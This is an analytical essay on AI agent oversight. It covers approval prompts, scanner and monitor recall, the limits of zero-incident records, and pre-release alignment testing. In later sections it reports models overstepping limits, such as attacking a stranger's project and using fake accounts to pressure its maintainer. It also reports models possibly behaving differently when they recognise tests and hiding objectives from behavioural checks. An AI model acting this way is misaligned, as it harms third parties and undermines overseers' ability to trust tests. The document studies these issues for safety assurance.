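When a rule can't settle whether to allow an action, firms often ask a person to approve it. The record of that approval usually shows that somebody using a particular account pressed a button at a particular time, but it may not show that this person had the authority to approve. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, software finds three exceptions to the guidelines in an application to insure $8.2 million of property. The agent summarises them as "one material issue", and a junior underwriter relies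 on that summary to approve the application. The rules require a senior underwriter to approve that amount, but the junior's account has access to the approval button.

The record is also weak evidence that the reviewer was paying attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before it ran commands or changed files. Users accepted 93% of these requests according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Neither number proves that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe and a careful reviewer would have approved them too. Testing whether people are paying attention requires showing them a request they should refuse.

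Anthropic tested whether people would refuse dangerous commands when asked to approve them. Partway through coding sessions with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced one ordinary approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command that would not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had answered 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier that Anthropic had built to replace the approval prompts blocked 89% of the same commands.

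Anthropic published this study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't risking their own work, so an engineer guarding a live database might well do better. But the decline over a session is harder to explain by low stakes, since the stakes were equally low at the start. A tired human also seems to add little as a second check, because the testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed. Adding those six would have raised its catch rate by about half a percentage point.

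The classifier also makes errors about what users have approved. In an earlier Anthropic test, it allowed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. A user who says "clean up the PR", for example, hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

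### Why people approve things they should refuse

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and to discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. Approving an agent's request usually takes one click, while refusing it means working out what to do instead.

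The problem is much older than AI agents. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) traces it to Bainbridge's 1983 observation that automation leaves people with monitoring, the job they do worst. It also cites Green's 2022 argument that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms work as rubber stamps in practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that automation leaves people least prepared for rare events and situations that demand skill, where oversight matters most.

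People sometimes approve harmful actions partly because the prompt doesn't explain what the action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command without explaining its effect. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust in the agent.

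Better prompts do seem to help. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them on requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
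| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the combined effect, for example that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, may have helped further, but the study was too small to rule out chance. Even with the best display, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. Reviewers who see one unsafe request in a thousand have much less reason to stay alert.

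An approval record would be more informative if it included what the reviewer saw and how long they took to decide. Approving a twelve-step task in two seconds is good evidence that the reviewer didn't read it. A slow approval is weaker evidence of care, because the reviewer may have been doing something else.

### Asking less often

If people's attention runs out, it makes sense to ask them to make fewer, more important decisions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys ways to do this. Some tools let an agent work freely inside a sandbox, an isolated area where it can do little harm, and ask the user only when an action would reach outside it. Others ask the user to review a whole plan before work starts. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. This gap shows that people don't approve everything by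 reflex, though it may exist because plans are wrong more often than commands.

The evidence for scoped approval, which covers a defined class of actions in advance, is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action individually. A second group set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. In a third group, a model reviewed the actions.

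Participants with standing rules saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but they blocked 20 percentage points less of the overreach than participants who were asked about every action. They set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", so the rules seldom decided whether an action went ahead. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. The groups differed in several ways, so the study can't show why people with standing rules approved more.

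An approval can also be so broad that it checks nothing. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing permission for shell commands, and Anthropic considers almost all of these permissions broad enough to let the agent run practically anything. Every later command under such a permission is on record as approved by the user, even though the user never saw the command.

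There is still a good case for asking less often, provided that the scope is narrow and the reviewer sees the combined effect. The retailer could batch refunds daily and group them by household. A reviewer would then see the full £1,680 going to one household, which twelve separate prompts would have hidden. The record should state the limits of the approval, including the amount, recipients and expiry date, so that nobody can later apply the approval to something else.

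The retailer could also test its reviewers as Anthropic tested its own participants, by occasionally planting a refund request that they should refuse. If the reviewers caught only one in seven, as Anthropic's testers did, the board would have a much better idea of how far to trust the other approvals in its file.

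## How much does it prove that a scanner or monitor found nothing?

The retailer could test its scanner with planted faults, just as it could test its reviewers with planted refund requests. The share of faults a scanner catches is its recall, and a reader who doesn't know the recall can conclude little from a report of no findings. The reader also needs the false-alarm rate, the share of harmless items the scanner flags, because any scanner can reach perfect recall by flagging everything. Neither number helps if the danger was in something the scanner doesn't check.

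### What scanners search for

Firms point scanners at six main parts of an AI system:

| What the tool scans | What it searches for | What lies outside its search |
|---|---|---|
| Software dependencies (other people's code that a program relies on) | Versions with publicly known flaws, or code that resembles malware | Flaws nobody has reported yet, and mistakes in the firm's own code |
| Model files | Instructions that would run harmful code on the user's computer | What the model has learned to say or do |
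| Agent tools | Suspicious tool descriptions and, in some scanners, flaws in the code behind them | Tools built into the agent itself |
| Skills (add-on packages of instructions and scripts for agents) | Harmful code or harmful instructions | How the agent behaves when it uses a harmless skill |
| Configurations | Permissions that the agent's task doesn't need | Misuse of the permissions it does need |
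| Replies to automated attack prompts | Replies that show an attack succeeded | Attacks missing from the scanner's collection |

None of these searches would have turned up the empty-box fraud.

A scanner may also find nothing because the attack lies outside what it checks. Cisco's scanner for agent tools checks the list of tools that an outside server offers to an agent. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) applied it to 1,907 agent sessions that had such a list. The scanner could not examine another 2,068 sessions, which involved no server and covered attacks that arrive by other routes, such as files, web pages and the agent's memory. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tried a different scanner on deliberately malicious tool servers. That scanner detected only four, all with harmful tool descriptions, because it concentrates on descriptions and largely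 ignores the rest of the server.

Sometimes a scanner fails on files it should be able to read. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran several scanners on 1,051 model files in Pickle, a format that can carry executable instructions. One scanner, ModelScan, finished scanning only 79.3% of the files. Its published miss rate leaves out the rest, so a firm that knew only the miss rate would overestimate how well ModelScan works.

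A dependency scanner may display a component without having checked it for flaws, which could create "a false sense of security", according to *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners* (2025). Two of the scanners in the paper warned users when they skipped a component. A clean report is much more useful if it lists what the scanner examined and what it skipped.

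### Misses and false alarms

With most scanners, catching more malicious software means raising more false alarms, because harmless and malicious software often do the same things. The same command can start a routine build or hand control of a computer to an attacker. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 tools on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main public library of JavaScript code. Recall, the share of malicious packages that a tool caught, ranged from 44% to 99%. Precision, the share of flagged packages that were malicious, ranged from 50% to almost 100%. The tool with the highest recall had almost the lowest precision because it flagged nearly every package that used a sensitive function.

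The trade-off isn't fixed, though. Two of the tools used the same language model and had nearly identical precision, but one caught 94% of the malware and the other 44%. The better one gave the model examples of known malware to compare with each package. The study also found that recall figures can go out of date quickly. One detector's recall fell from 87% on malware from 2021 to 39% on malware from 2023, as malicious packages became simpler and looked more like ordinary ones. Tools that analyse code couldn't detect about a fifth of the malware, because the attack was outside what they scan.

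Scanners that compare dependencies with lists of known flaws raise many false alarms. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, checked a set of alerts by hand and found that 92.0% were false, mostly because the program never ran the flawed part of the component. This is a share of alerts, so it doesn't measure how often the scanners flag harmless components. Checking which functions a program calls removed 61.9% of the false alerts.

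Two such scanners can also disagree about the same software. A review, *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), cites a comparison on 1,151 software inventories in which Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype reported 43,553. A firm could cut its reported vulnerabilities by about 86% just by switching from Trivy to Grype.

Qin and colleagues found that ModelScan missed 8.4% of the malicious model files it finished scanning and flagged 4.9% of the harmless ones. PickleScan, which the model-sharing site Hugging Face uses, missed none but flagged 28.7% of the harmless files. A third scanner flagged 99.5% of them. The researchers' own scanner, which uses a language model to judge what each file was meant to do, missed none and flagged only 0.7%. With a smaller language model, the same scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, so a measured detection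 rate applies only to the scanner version and components tested.

Scanners did worse on real malicious models that people had uploaded. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, built a tool that runs each model and monitors its effects on the computer. Among 145,000 models uploaded to three public sites in spring 2026, the tool found 41 malicious ones. Four existing scanners caught 29%, 56%, 80% and 93% of these. The comparison favours the new tool because the list contains only models it found. In a subset of 10,000 models, the existing scanners together flagged 565. Eight of these proved malicious, and the new tool caught five of the eight.

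Results for agent tools look similar. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) introduces a scanner that missed 7.7% of servers with known flaws, while two existing scanners each missed more than 60%. One of the existing scanners also flagged powerful but legitimate tools as unsafe because it checked their descriptions instead of their code.

*MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested scanners on 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 harmless ones. Across 12 scanner configurations, the share of malicious skills caught ranged from 8.7% to 98.4%. The configuration that caught the most also flagged 937 of the harmless skills. VirusTotal, a Google service that combines many antivirus engines, flagged only four harmless skills but caught just 21.6% of the malicious ones.

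VirusTotal's recall rises to about 88% if the test includes only malicious skills collected from public sites. Two accounts uploaded 81% of those skills, so a scanner that recognised a few campaigns would score very well. Most of the other malicious skills in the benchmark came from a generator that the researchers built to cover many kinds of attack. Both recall figures are correct, but a firm worried about a new kind of attack should give more weight to the lower one.

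Scanner makers report better results. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) gives scores above 0.98 out of 1 for the skill scanner AI-Infra-Guard running on the strongest language models. Guo and colleagues ran the same scanner with a smaller model and measured 86.6% recall. The stronger models may explain much of the gap, but the makers also tested the scanner on their own benchmark.

Scanners that send attack prompts to a model have a further weakness, because something has to decide whether each attack worked. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, studied a popular one called Garak. They kept the prompts and replies the same and changed only the evaluator, the component that judges success. In 22 of 25 attack categories, the two evaluators disagreed on more than 5% of the replies, and in six categories they disagreed on more than half. The reported success rate of attacks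 could move by up to 33% in either direction depending on the evaluator. A score of zero successful attacks therefore needs the evaluator's error rate beside it. (Tests of a model's behaviour before release raise other problems as well.)

### What a clean report is worth

Suppose a firm scans 10,000 components, of which 2% are malicious. Its scanner catches 80% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones.

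| | Flagged | Clean report | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Harmless | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 650 | 9,350 | 10,000 |

Of the 9,350 components that pass the scan, 40 are malicious, so a component with a clean report has about a 0.43% chance of being malicious. The scan was worth doing, because it cut the risk from 2% to less than a quarter of that. But a clean report is reassuring mostly because 98% of the components were harmless to begin with.

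The risk also grows with the number of components. If an agent relies on 50 components with clean reports, and each independently has a 0.43% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least one is malicious is 1 − (1 − 0.0043)^50, or about 19%. A firm with 50 clean reports may think the risk is much lower.

Using Guo and colleagues' measurements in place of the invented scanner shows how much the answer depends on the tool. These rows assume the same 10,000 components and the same 2%:

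| Scanner | Malicious components that pass | Harmless components flagged | Chance that a clean component is malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 157 | 10 | 1.6% |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 143 | 201 | 1.5% |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 27 | 1,519 | 0.32% |
| Sentry Skill Scanner (full mode) | 3 | 2,296 | 0.04% |

A clean report from either of the first two barely changes the firm's starting 2%. A clean report from the last is strong evidence, but staff have to deal with nearly 2,300 false alarms, and they may tire of them and dismiss a real one.

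The starting figure of 2% is realistic for some sources and far too high for others. Guo and colleagues cite a search by the security company Snyk that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills from one marketplace, or 1.9%. In *One Detector Fits All* (2025), a detector scanned 91,949 packages from the Python package repository PyPI over 37 days and found about 2.5 malicious ones a day, or roughly 0.1% of the total. At that rate, the invented scanner would let through only two malicious components in 10,000, but fewer than 2% of the components it flagged would be malicious. The PyPI study kept the review work manageable by setting its detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which left about two false alarms a day.

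Running a second scanner helps less than you would expect from multiplying the two miss rates. If two scanners each miss 20% of malicious components, together they miss 4% only if their misses are unrelated. Scanners that rely on similar rules tend to miss the same components. In the npm study, the best combinations did slightly better than the best single tool, but adding a tool that raised many false alarms to a good one could make the results worse.

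### Why a scanner has to beat flagging everything

Researchers often summarize a scanner's misses and false alarms with a score called F1. If P is precision and R is recall, then F1 = 2PR / (P + R). The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when both P and R are high. It weights precision and recall equally, which may not suit a firm that would lose far more from a miss than from a false alarm.

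An F1 score is hard to interpret without a trivial baseline, the score of a method that requires no skill. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 1,187 configurations from six sources to test methods for finding agents that have more permissions than they need. A set of five rules based on published security guidance scored 0.654, compared with 0.601 for flagging every permission.

The baseline scores so well because many of the permissions are unnecessary. It flags everything, so its recall is 1, and its score implies a precision of about 0.43. The rule set has a recall of 0.910 and a precision of about 0.51, so it misses 9% of the unnecessary permissions and about half of its flags are wrong. If the pooled score counts each permission equally, about one in six of the permissions the rules did not flag was unnecessary.

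The pooled score also hides large differences between sources. Zhao and colleagues reran the test for *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* and published these scores:

| Source of configurations | Flag everything | Rule set |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI (software for building teams of agents) | 0.388 | 0.448 |
| n8n (workflow templates) | 0.154 | 0.411 |
| Tool servers | 0.654 | 0.644 |
| InjecAgent (a test set of attacks on agents) | 0.750 | 0.961 |
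| SWE-agent (a coding agent) | 0.574 | 0.570 |
| Synthetic configurations | 0.763 | 0.842 |

On two of the six sources, the rule set does slightly worse than flagging everything. Its largest gain is on n8n, where it scores 0.411 against a baseline of 0.154.

Its best score, 0.961 on InjecAgent, is the least informative. In that source, the permission that the agent needs always comes first in the list, so a rule that accepts the first permission and flags the others, without reading any of them, gets a perfect 1.000. CatchBench reports this flaw in its own data and warns that a score there measures how the data was assembled. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a benchmark of malicious skills, guards against a related problem by keeping three whole sources out of training in one of its tests, so that a detector can't do well merely by learning patterns specific to the sources it trained on.

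Monitors that watch agents need the same baseline. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* also tested a standard monitor that checks a computer's low-level activity against a set of rules. It caught every attack, so a vendor could truthfully advertise its recall as 100%. But it also flagged every harmless session, because its makers had set the rules for ordinary servers and the agent's normal behaviour triggered them.

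### A run without recorded incidents

Another kind of clean report is a period in which a monitor records no incidents. Suppose the retailer's agent has taken 100,000 actions and its monitor has recorded no incidents. This is evidence that incidents are rare, and a short calculation shows how strong it is.

Let p be the chance that any one action causes an incident, and assume that the monitor catches every incident. If the actions are independent, the chance that n of them pass without an incident is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

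(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so np is about 3 and p is about 3/n.

If a monitor checks 100,000 actions and flags none, the statistical rule of three puts an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the true rate of flagged actions. If the rate were any higher, a run this clean would happen less than one time in twenty. The true rate could be far lower than the bound.

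But few monitors catch everything. If a monitor catches a share s of incidents, the chance that an action leads to a recorded incident is ps. Replacing p with ps gives a bound of about 3/(ns). If the retailer's monitor catches a fifth of incidents, the bound rises to 15 in 100,000, so around 15 incidents could have happened during the run without the monitor recording any.

A firm with no estimate of s has no bound, because the bound grows without limit as s approaches zero. The firm can estimate s roughly by planting incidents. If it plants 50 and the monitor catches ten, the best estimate of s is a fifth, but s could plausibly be as low as a tenth, which would double the bound to 30 in 100,000. Planted incidents also resemble only the problems that somebody thought of.

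### How AI deployments break the assumptions

The rule of three assumes that the actions are independent, that the system stays the same, and that people keep using it in the same way. All three assumptions often fail for deployed agents.

Actions within one conversation tend to go right or wrong together. If the retailer's 100,000 actions came from 2,000 conversations, the effective number of trials could be closer to 2,000, and the bound with perfect detection would then be 3 in 2,000, fifty times higher. Conversations aren't fully independent either. If word of the empty-box trick spreads on a forum, hundreds of customers may try it in the same week, after months when nobody did.

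The system also changes whenever the supplier updates the model or the retailer edits the agent's instructions. Strictly, the count starts again each time. If the agent had six versions in six months, with equal traffic, the current one has taken about 16,700 actions, and its bound is 18 in 100,000 even with perfect detection. Restarting the count may be too strict, since a small change probably leaves most of the agent's behaviour the same, but somebody then has to argue that the change was small, using something other than the clean record.

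The way customers use the system also changes as the shop adds products, enters new markets or attracts more determined fraudsters. A clean record with customers who weren't trying to cheat is little evidence of how the system will handle those who are.

The correction for missed incidents also assumes that the monitor is equally likely to catch every kind of incident. A monitor might catch 90% of refunds above the limit and almost none of the conversations in which the agent invents a policy. Averaging these rates into a single s would make the monitor seem much better at catching invented policies than it is, so each kind of harm needs its own s and its own bound.

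### Failure rates too low to test

Even when all the assumptions hold, testing can't establish a very low failure rate in any reasonable time. Engineers in aviation and other safety-critical industries faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers software whose acceptable chance of failure is between one in ten million and one in a billion on a mission of one to ten hours. By the rule of three, showing a rate below one failure in a billion hours requires three billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once.

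Butler and Finelli also rejected two apparent shortcuts. One was to extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, but they showed that this still requires far too much testing. The other was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and use the majority output. The calculated reliability then depends on the versions failing independently, and confirming that at such low failure rates would itself take an impractical amount of testing. The same objection applies when a firm multiplies the miss rates of several scanners to estimate how often they would all miss a problem.

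In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) also concluded that the dependability people required of critical software was often beyond what anyone could demonstrate, whether or not engineers could achieve it. They recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) that requirements for failure rates below one in a billion per hour had prompted the paper. A system might have met such a requirement, but its makers could not have shown this by testing.

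Suppose someone starts out treating every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n trials without a failure, that person should put the chance of another n without a failure at (n + 1)/(2n + 1), which is about one half when n is large. A year without a failure therefore supports only about even odds of a second such year, unless there is some other reason to trust the system.

Some proposed limits for AI are in this range. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a one in ten million chance per year of a mass-casualty event. Supporting a claim by this method that a system meets that limit would take 30 million years of operation without such an event. Any case for meeting it has to rest mainly on something else, such as evidence that the model is unable to cause one.

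Ashmore (2014) draws a less gloomy lesson from the 1993 papers. In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, he argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, Ashmore adds, a firm that only follows a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international safety standard for electronic systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

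The retailer needs far less evidence than an aircraft would. To show that fewer than 0.5% of its refunds are wrongful, by the rule of three, it needs to check about 600 and find none wrongful. It could draw them at random from the payment provider's records, which would include refunds that never reached the agent's log, and have staff compare each one with the carrier's delivery data. Random selection also meets the rule's assumption of independence, because refunds from a week with a burst of fraud are as likely to be chosen as any others. If staff would notice only half of the wrongful refunds, the retailer would need to check 1,200. The result would cover only past refunds, and would put an upper limit on how many were wrongful but not on their value. A few people could produce it in a week or two.

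## What do safety tests before release say about the deployed system?

The retailer didn't build the model behind its refund agent, so the board's file will probably also contain the supplier's system card, the developer's report on how the model did in tests before release. Most of these tests are behavioural evaluations, which judge a model by its outputs and actions without examining its internal workings. A board member who reads that the model passed may conclude that the deployed agent is safe.

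That conclusion requires three things. The tests have to be valid, meaning that they measure the property the board cares about. The results have to be robust, meaning that they would be much the same if somebody reworded the prompts, allowed more attempts or attacked with more skill. And the results have to transfer to the deployed agent, with the retailer's own instructions, tools and customers. Suppose the card reports that the model refused 99% of requests to help with fraud. Customers who use the empty-box trick ask for a refund, not for help with fraud, so the inference fails on validity.

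Validity is hardest to establish for alignment tests. Unlike capability tests, which measure what a model can do, they try to find out what it will do when it has a chance to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, called alignment tests "still nascent" in *Investigating models for misalignment* (November 2025).

Capability scores can also mislead, as two mid-2026 findings in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* show. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, which can inflate scores. It also found that raising the usual caps on computing power changed the capability it measured, so capped tests can understate what a model can do. A developer who offers a low score as proof that a model can't do something dangerous has to show that the testers tried hard enough to get the model to do it.

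### Claims that a hidden property is absent

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that behavioural tests can't establish that a model lacks a hidden property. One example is a hidden objective, which the model pursues only when it expects nobody to notice. If a model with such an objective behaves impeccably whenever it suspects a test, testers can collect the same outputs from it as from a model without one. Any rule based only on those outputs must then give both models the same verdict.

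Zhao and colleagues' proof about an agent's own log works the same way, but in that case a second record could supply the missing information. A second record can't do that for tests before release, because the test record may already be complete and accurate, and the behaviour that matters hasn't happened yet.

The argument is airtight only for a model that hides perfectly, though. Let h be the share of models with a hidden objective that would pass every test, and assume that models without one always pass. If a tester starts with a 5% suspicion, a pass changes it to:

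0.05h / (0.05h + 0.95)

If h is 0.2, a pass lowers the suspicion to about 1%, which makes it useful evidence. If h is 0.9, the suspicion falls only to 4.5%. So "cannot verify" is right, but a pass can still lower the odds, and the dispute is over the size of h. Researchers can estimate h roughly by training models to have hidden objectives and counting how many the testers miss, much as the retailer could plant incidents to test its monitor. Objectives that arise by accident may be harder to catch than planted ones, and h will rise if models get better at recognising tests.

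Seth and Sankarapu call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproducibly check it under comparable conditions, or if the structure of the evidence doesn't support the step from the evidence to the claim. A fragile claim may still be true. They accept that behavioural tests are enough to show that a model has a capability, or to put limits on bias and on failures with specified kinds of input. They object to relying on these tests for claims that a model has no hidden objective or doesn't deceive, where being wrong could have very large consequences.

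### The audit gap

Seth and Sankarapu then compare what governance documents call for with what outside testers can check. They rank access to a model on five levels. At the lowest, behavioural access, a tester can only send the model inputs and read its outputs. Higher levels add documentation, then internal data such as activations (the numbers a model computes as it works), then the full weights and training data, and finally the legal powers of a state. For each document, A is the level of access that its accepted evidence depends on, and V is the highest level that independent testers such as AISI and METR routinely get. When V is lower than A, the difference is the audit gap.

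The inventory has 21 rows. Seventeen are laws, codes and national policies, and the other four, including a vetoed Californian bill, are for comparison. Green means testers have the access they need, amber means special access agreements could close the gap, and red means nobody yet provides the necessary access at scale. Sixteen rows are amber and three are red. Singapore's testing scheme is partly green because tests can settle many of its claims, and a United Nations resolution has no colour.

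The inventory is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four rows against the original legal texts, and their discussion refers to four red rows where the table has three. More seriously, the colours don't follow from the formula. Eight amber rows list behavioural access as the only access the accepted evidence assumes. Outside testers already have that access, so by definition these rows should be green. The amber makes sense only if A means the access needed to check the underlying claim. On that reading, the inventory applies the argument about hidden properties to 21 documents, so it can't be stronger than that argument.

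Seth and Sankarapu also acknowledge that regulators ask for a documented process in many of these documents because they know that nobody can fully verify the outcome. That is a reasonable way to regulate, but a firm's compliance is not proof that a model has no hidden objective.

### Models that recognise a test

Passing a safety test is weaker evidence of safety if models behave differently when they think they are being tested, and an accident in 2026 produced unusually detailed evidence on whether they do. In July, UK AISI asked Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released in June, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had left internet access on, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models were off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected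 real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack in a simulation without internet access. Before each run, they edited the model's summary of its earlier work, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the internet was real. After about four of these edits, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that attacking was out of scope and would harm a real person. After all 16, it still continued the attack in each of 25 runs. Adding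 a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to three runs in 25.

Six of the seven models in this comparison often attacked in conditions where they answered, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The exception was Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model. The size of the mismatch depends on the question, since only three models showed it clearly when asked just whether the maintainer was real. Still, a model's answers about an action in a test are poor evidence of whether it will take that action.

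Järviniemi and colleagues built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges and tested eight models on them to find out whether the attack was a one-off. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody outside the exercise and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its written reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
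| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons, which a summary listing only the scores would leave out. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it saw practical obstacles, such as trouble creating an account, so it might well attack if doing so were easier. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that the attack was wrong or outside its task.

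Even Opus 5.5's result of zero is hard to interpret. Only 2% of Mythos 5's runs mentioned that it might be in an alignment test, while the newer Anthropic models raised this possibility much more often and attacked much less. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from better recognition of tests. In the earlier formula, h may have risen from one model to the next while the scores improved.

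Awareness that a test is simulated can also make a model look worse than it is, because the model may do things in a simulation that it would never do to real people. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may overstate what it would do on the real internet.

Such results should not be discounted entirely, because a model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a simulation could also believe this, wrongly, in deployment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access. A misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found no other incident as serious. OpenAI's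 system card for GPT-6.1 Sol, as Järviniemi and colleagues cite it, gives a rate of 0.76% for simulation awareness in the company's internal traffic, outside tests.

These findings support Seth and Sankarapu's doubts about good behaviour in tests, but they also count in favour of testing. Järviniemi and colleagues found the attacks, the mismatch with the models' stated judgement and the signs of test awareness without examining any model's internal workings, though they did read the models' full reasoning, which most customers never see. They caution that this reasoning comes from the models under investigation and is hard to verify. An agent's own log has the same problem. All their scenarios were cybersecurity challenges, so the percentages don't apply to an agent that handles refunds.

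### Is interpretability ready to help?

If outputs can't reveal a hidden objective, the obvious alternative is to look inside the model. Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, and Seth and Sankarapu propose adding it to the access that developers already give outside testers. In their pilot, the developer would state a claim and support it with three kinds of evidence:

- A linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads the model's activations and predicts whether a given property is present.
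- Activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different input to find out which parts of the model cause a behaviour.
- A comparison of the model before and after safety training, to check that the training produced the structure in question.

An outside tester would try to reproduce all three inside a secure enclave (hardware that keeps the model's weights secret), judge the results against thresholds set beforehand, and publish the outcome even if the attempt failed.

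Seth and Sankarapu cite two encouraging results. In an experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, linear probes caught 95–99% of deceptive responses while flagging 1% of honest ones. In a blind contest run by Marks and colleagues, teams with interpretability tools did materially better at uncovering a planted objective than a team without access to the model's data. But probes, like scanners, can produce mostly false alarms when what they detect is rare. If one response in 1,000 were deceptive, a probe with a 95% catch rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would raise more than ten false alarms for every deceptive response it caught.

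Sparse autoencoders, a popular method for breaking activations down into understandable parts, have done worse than simple probes on practical tasks. But a probe can give the same reading every time without tracking anything that matters for safety. Seth and Sankarapu regard this as the strongest objection to their proposal, and they ask for three kinds of evidence so that the conclusion doesn't depend on any single method.

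Model size is another obstacle. They judge that probes and smaller patching experiments are feasible now on models with 7 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They call full patching in an enclave "aspirational" for models above about 405 billion parameters, but the hidden objectives that worry people most would be in the largest models.

The pilot also leaves out the hardest claims. It covers only claims that a tester can settle with a set of held-out examples, such as that a model reliably refuses to give detailed help with making a bioweapon. Ordinary behavioural tests already provide a good deal of evidence about this. "This model has no hidden objective" wouldn't qualify, because nobody knows which examples would settle it. The pilot could give testers useful practice and might show whether a refusal has a stable internal cause, but even if it succeeded,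 testers still wouldn't know how to settle the hardest claims.

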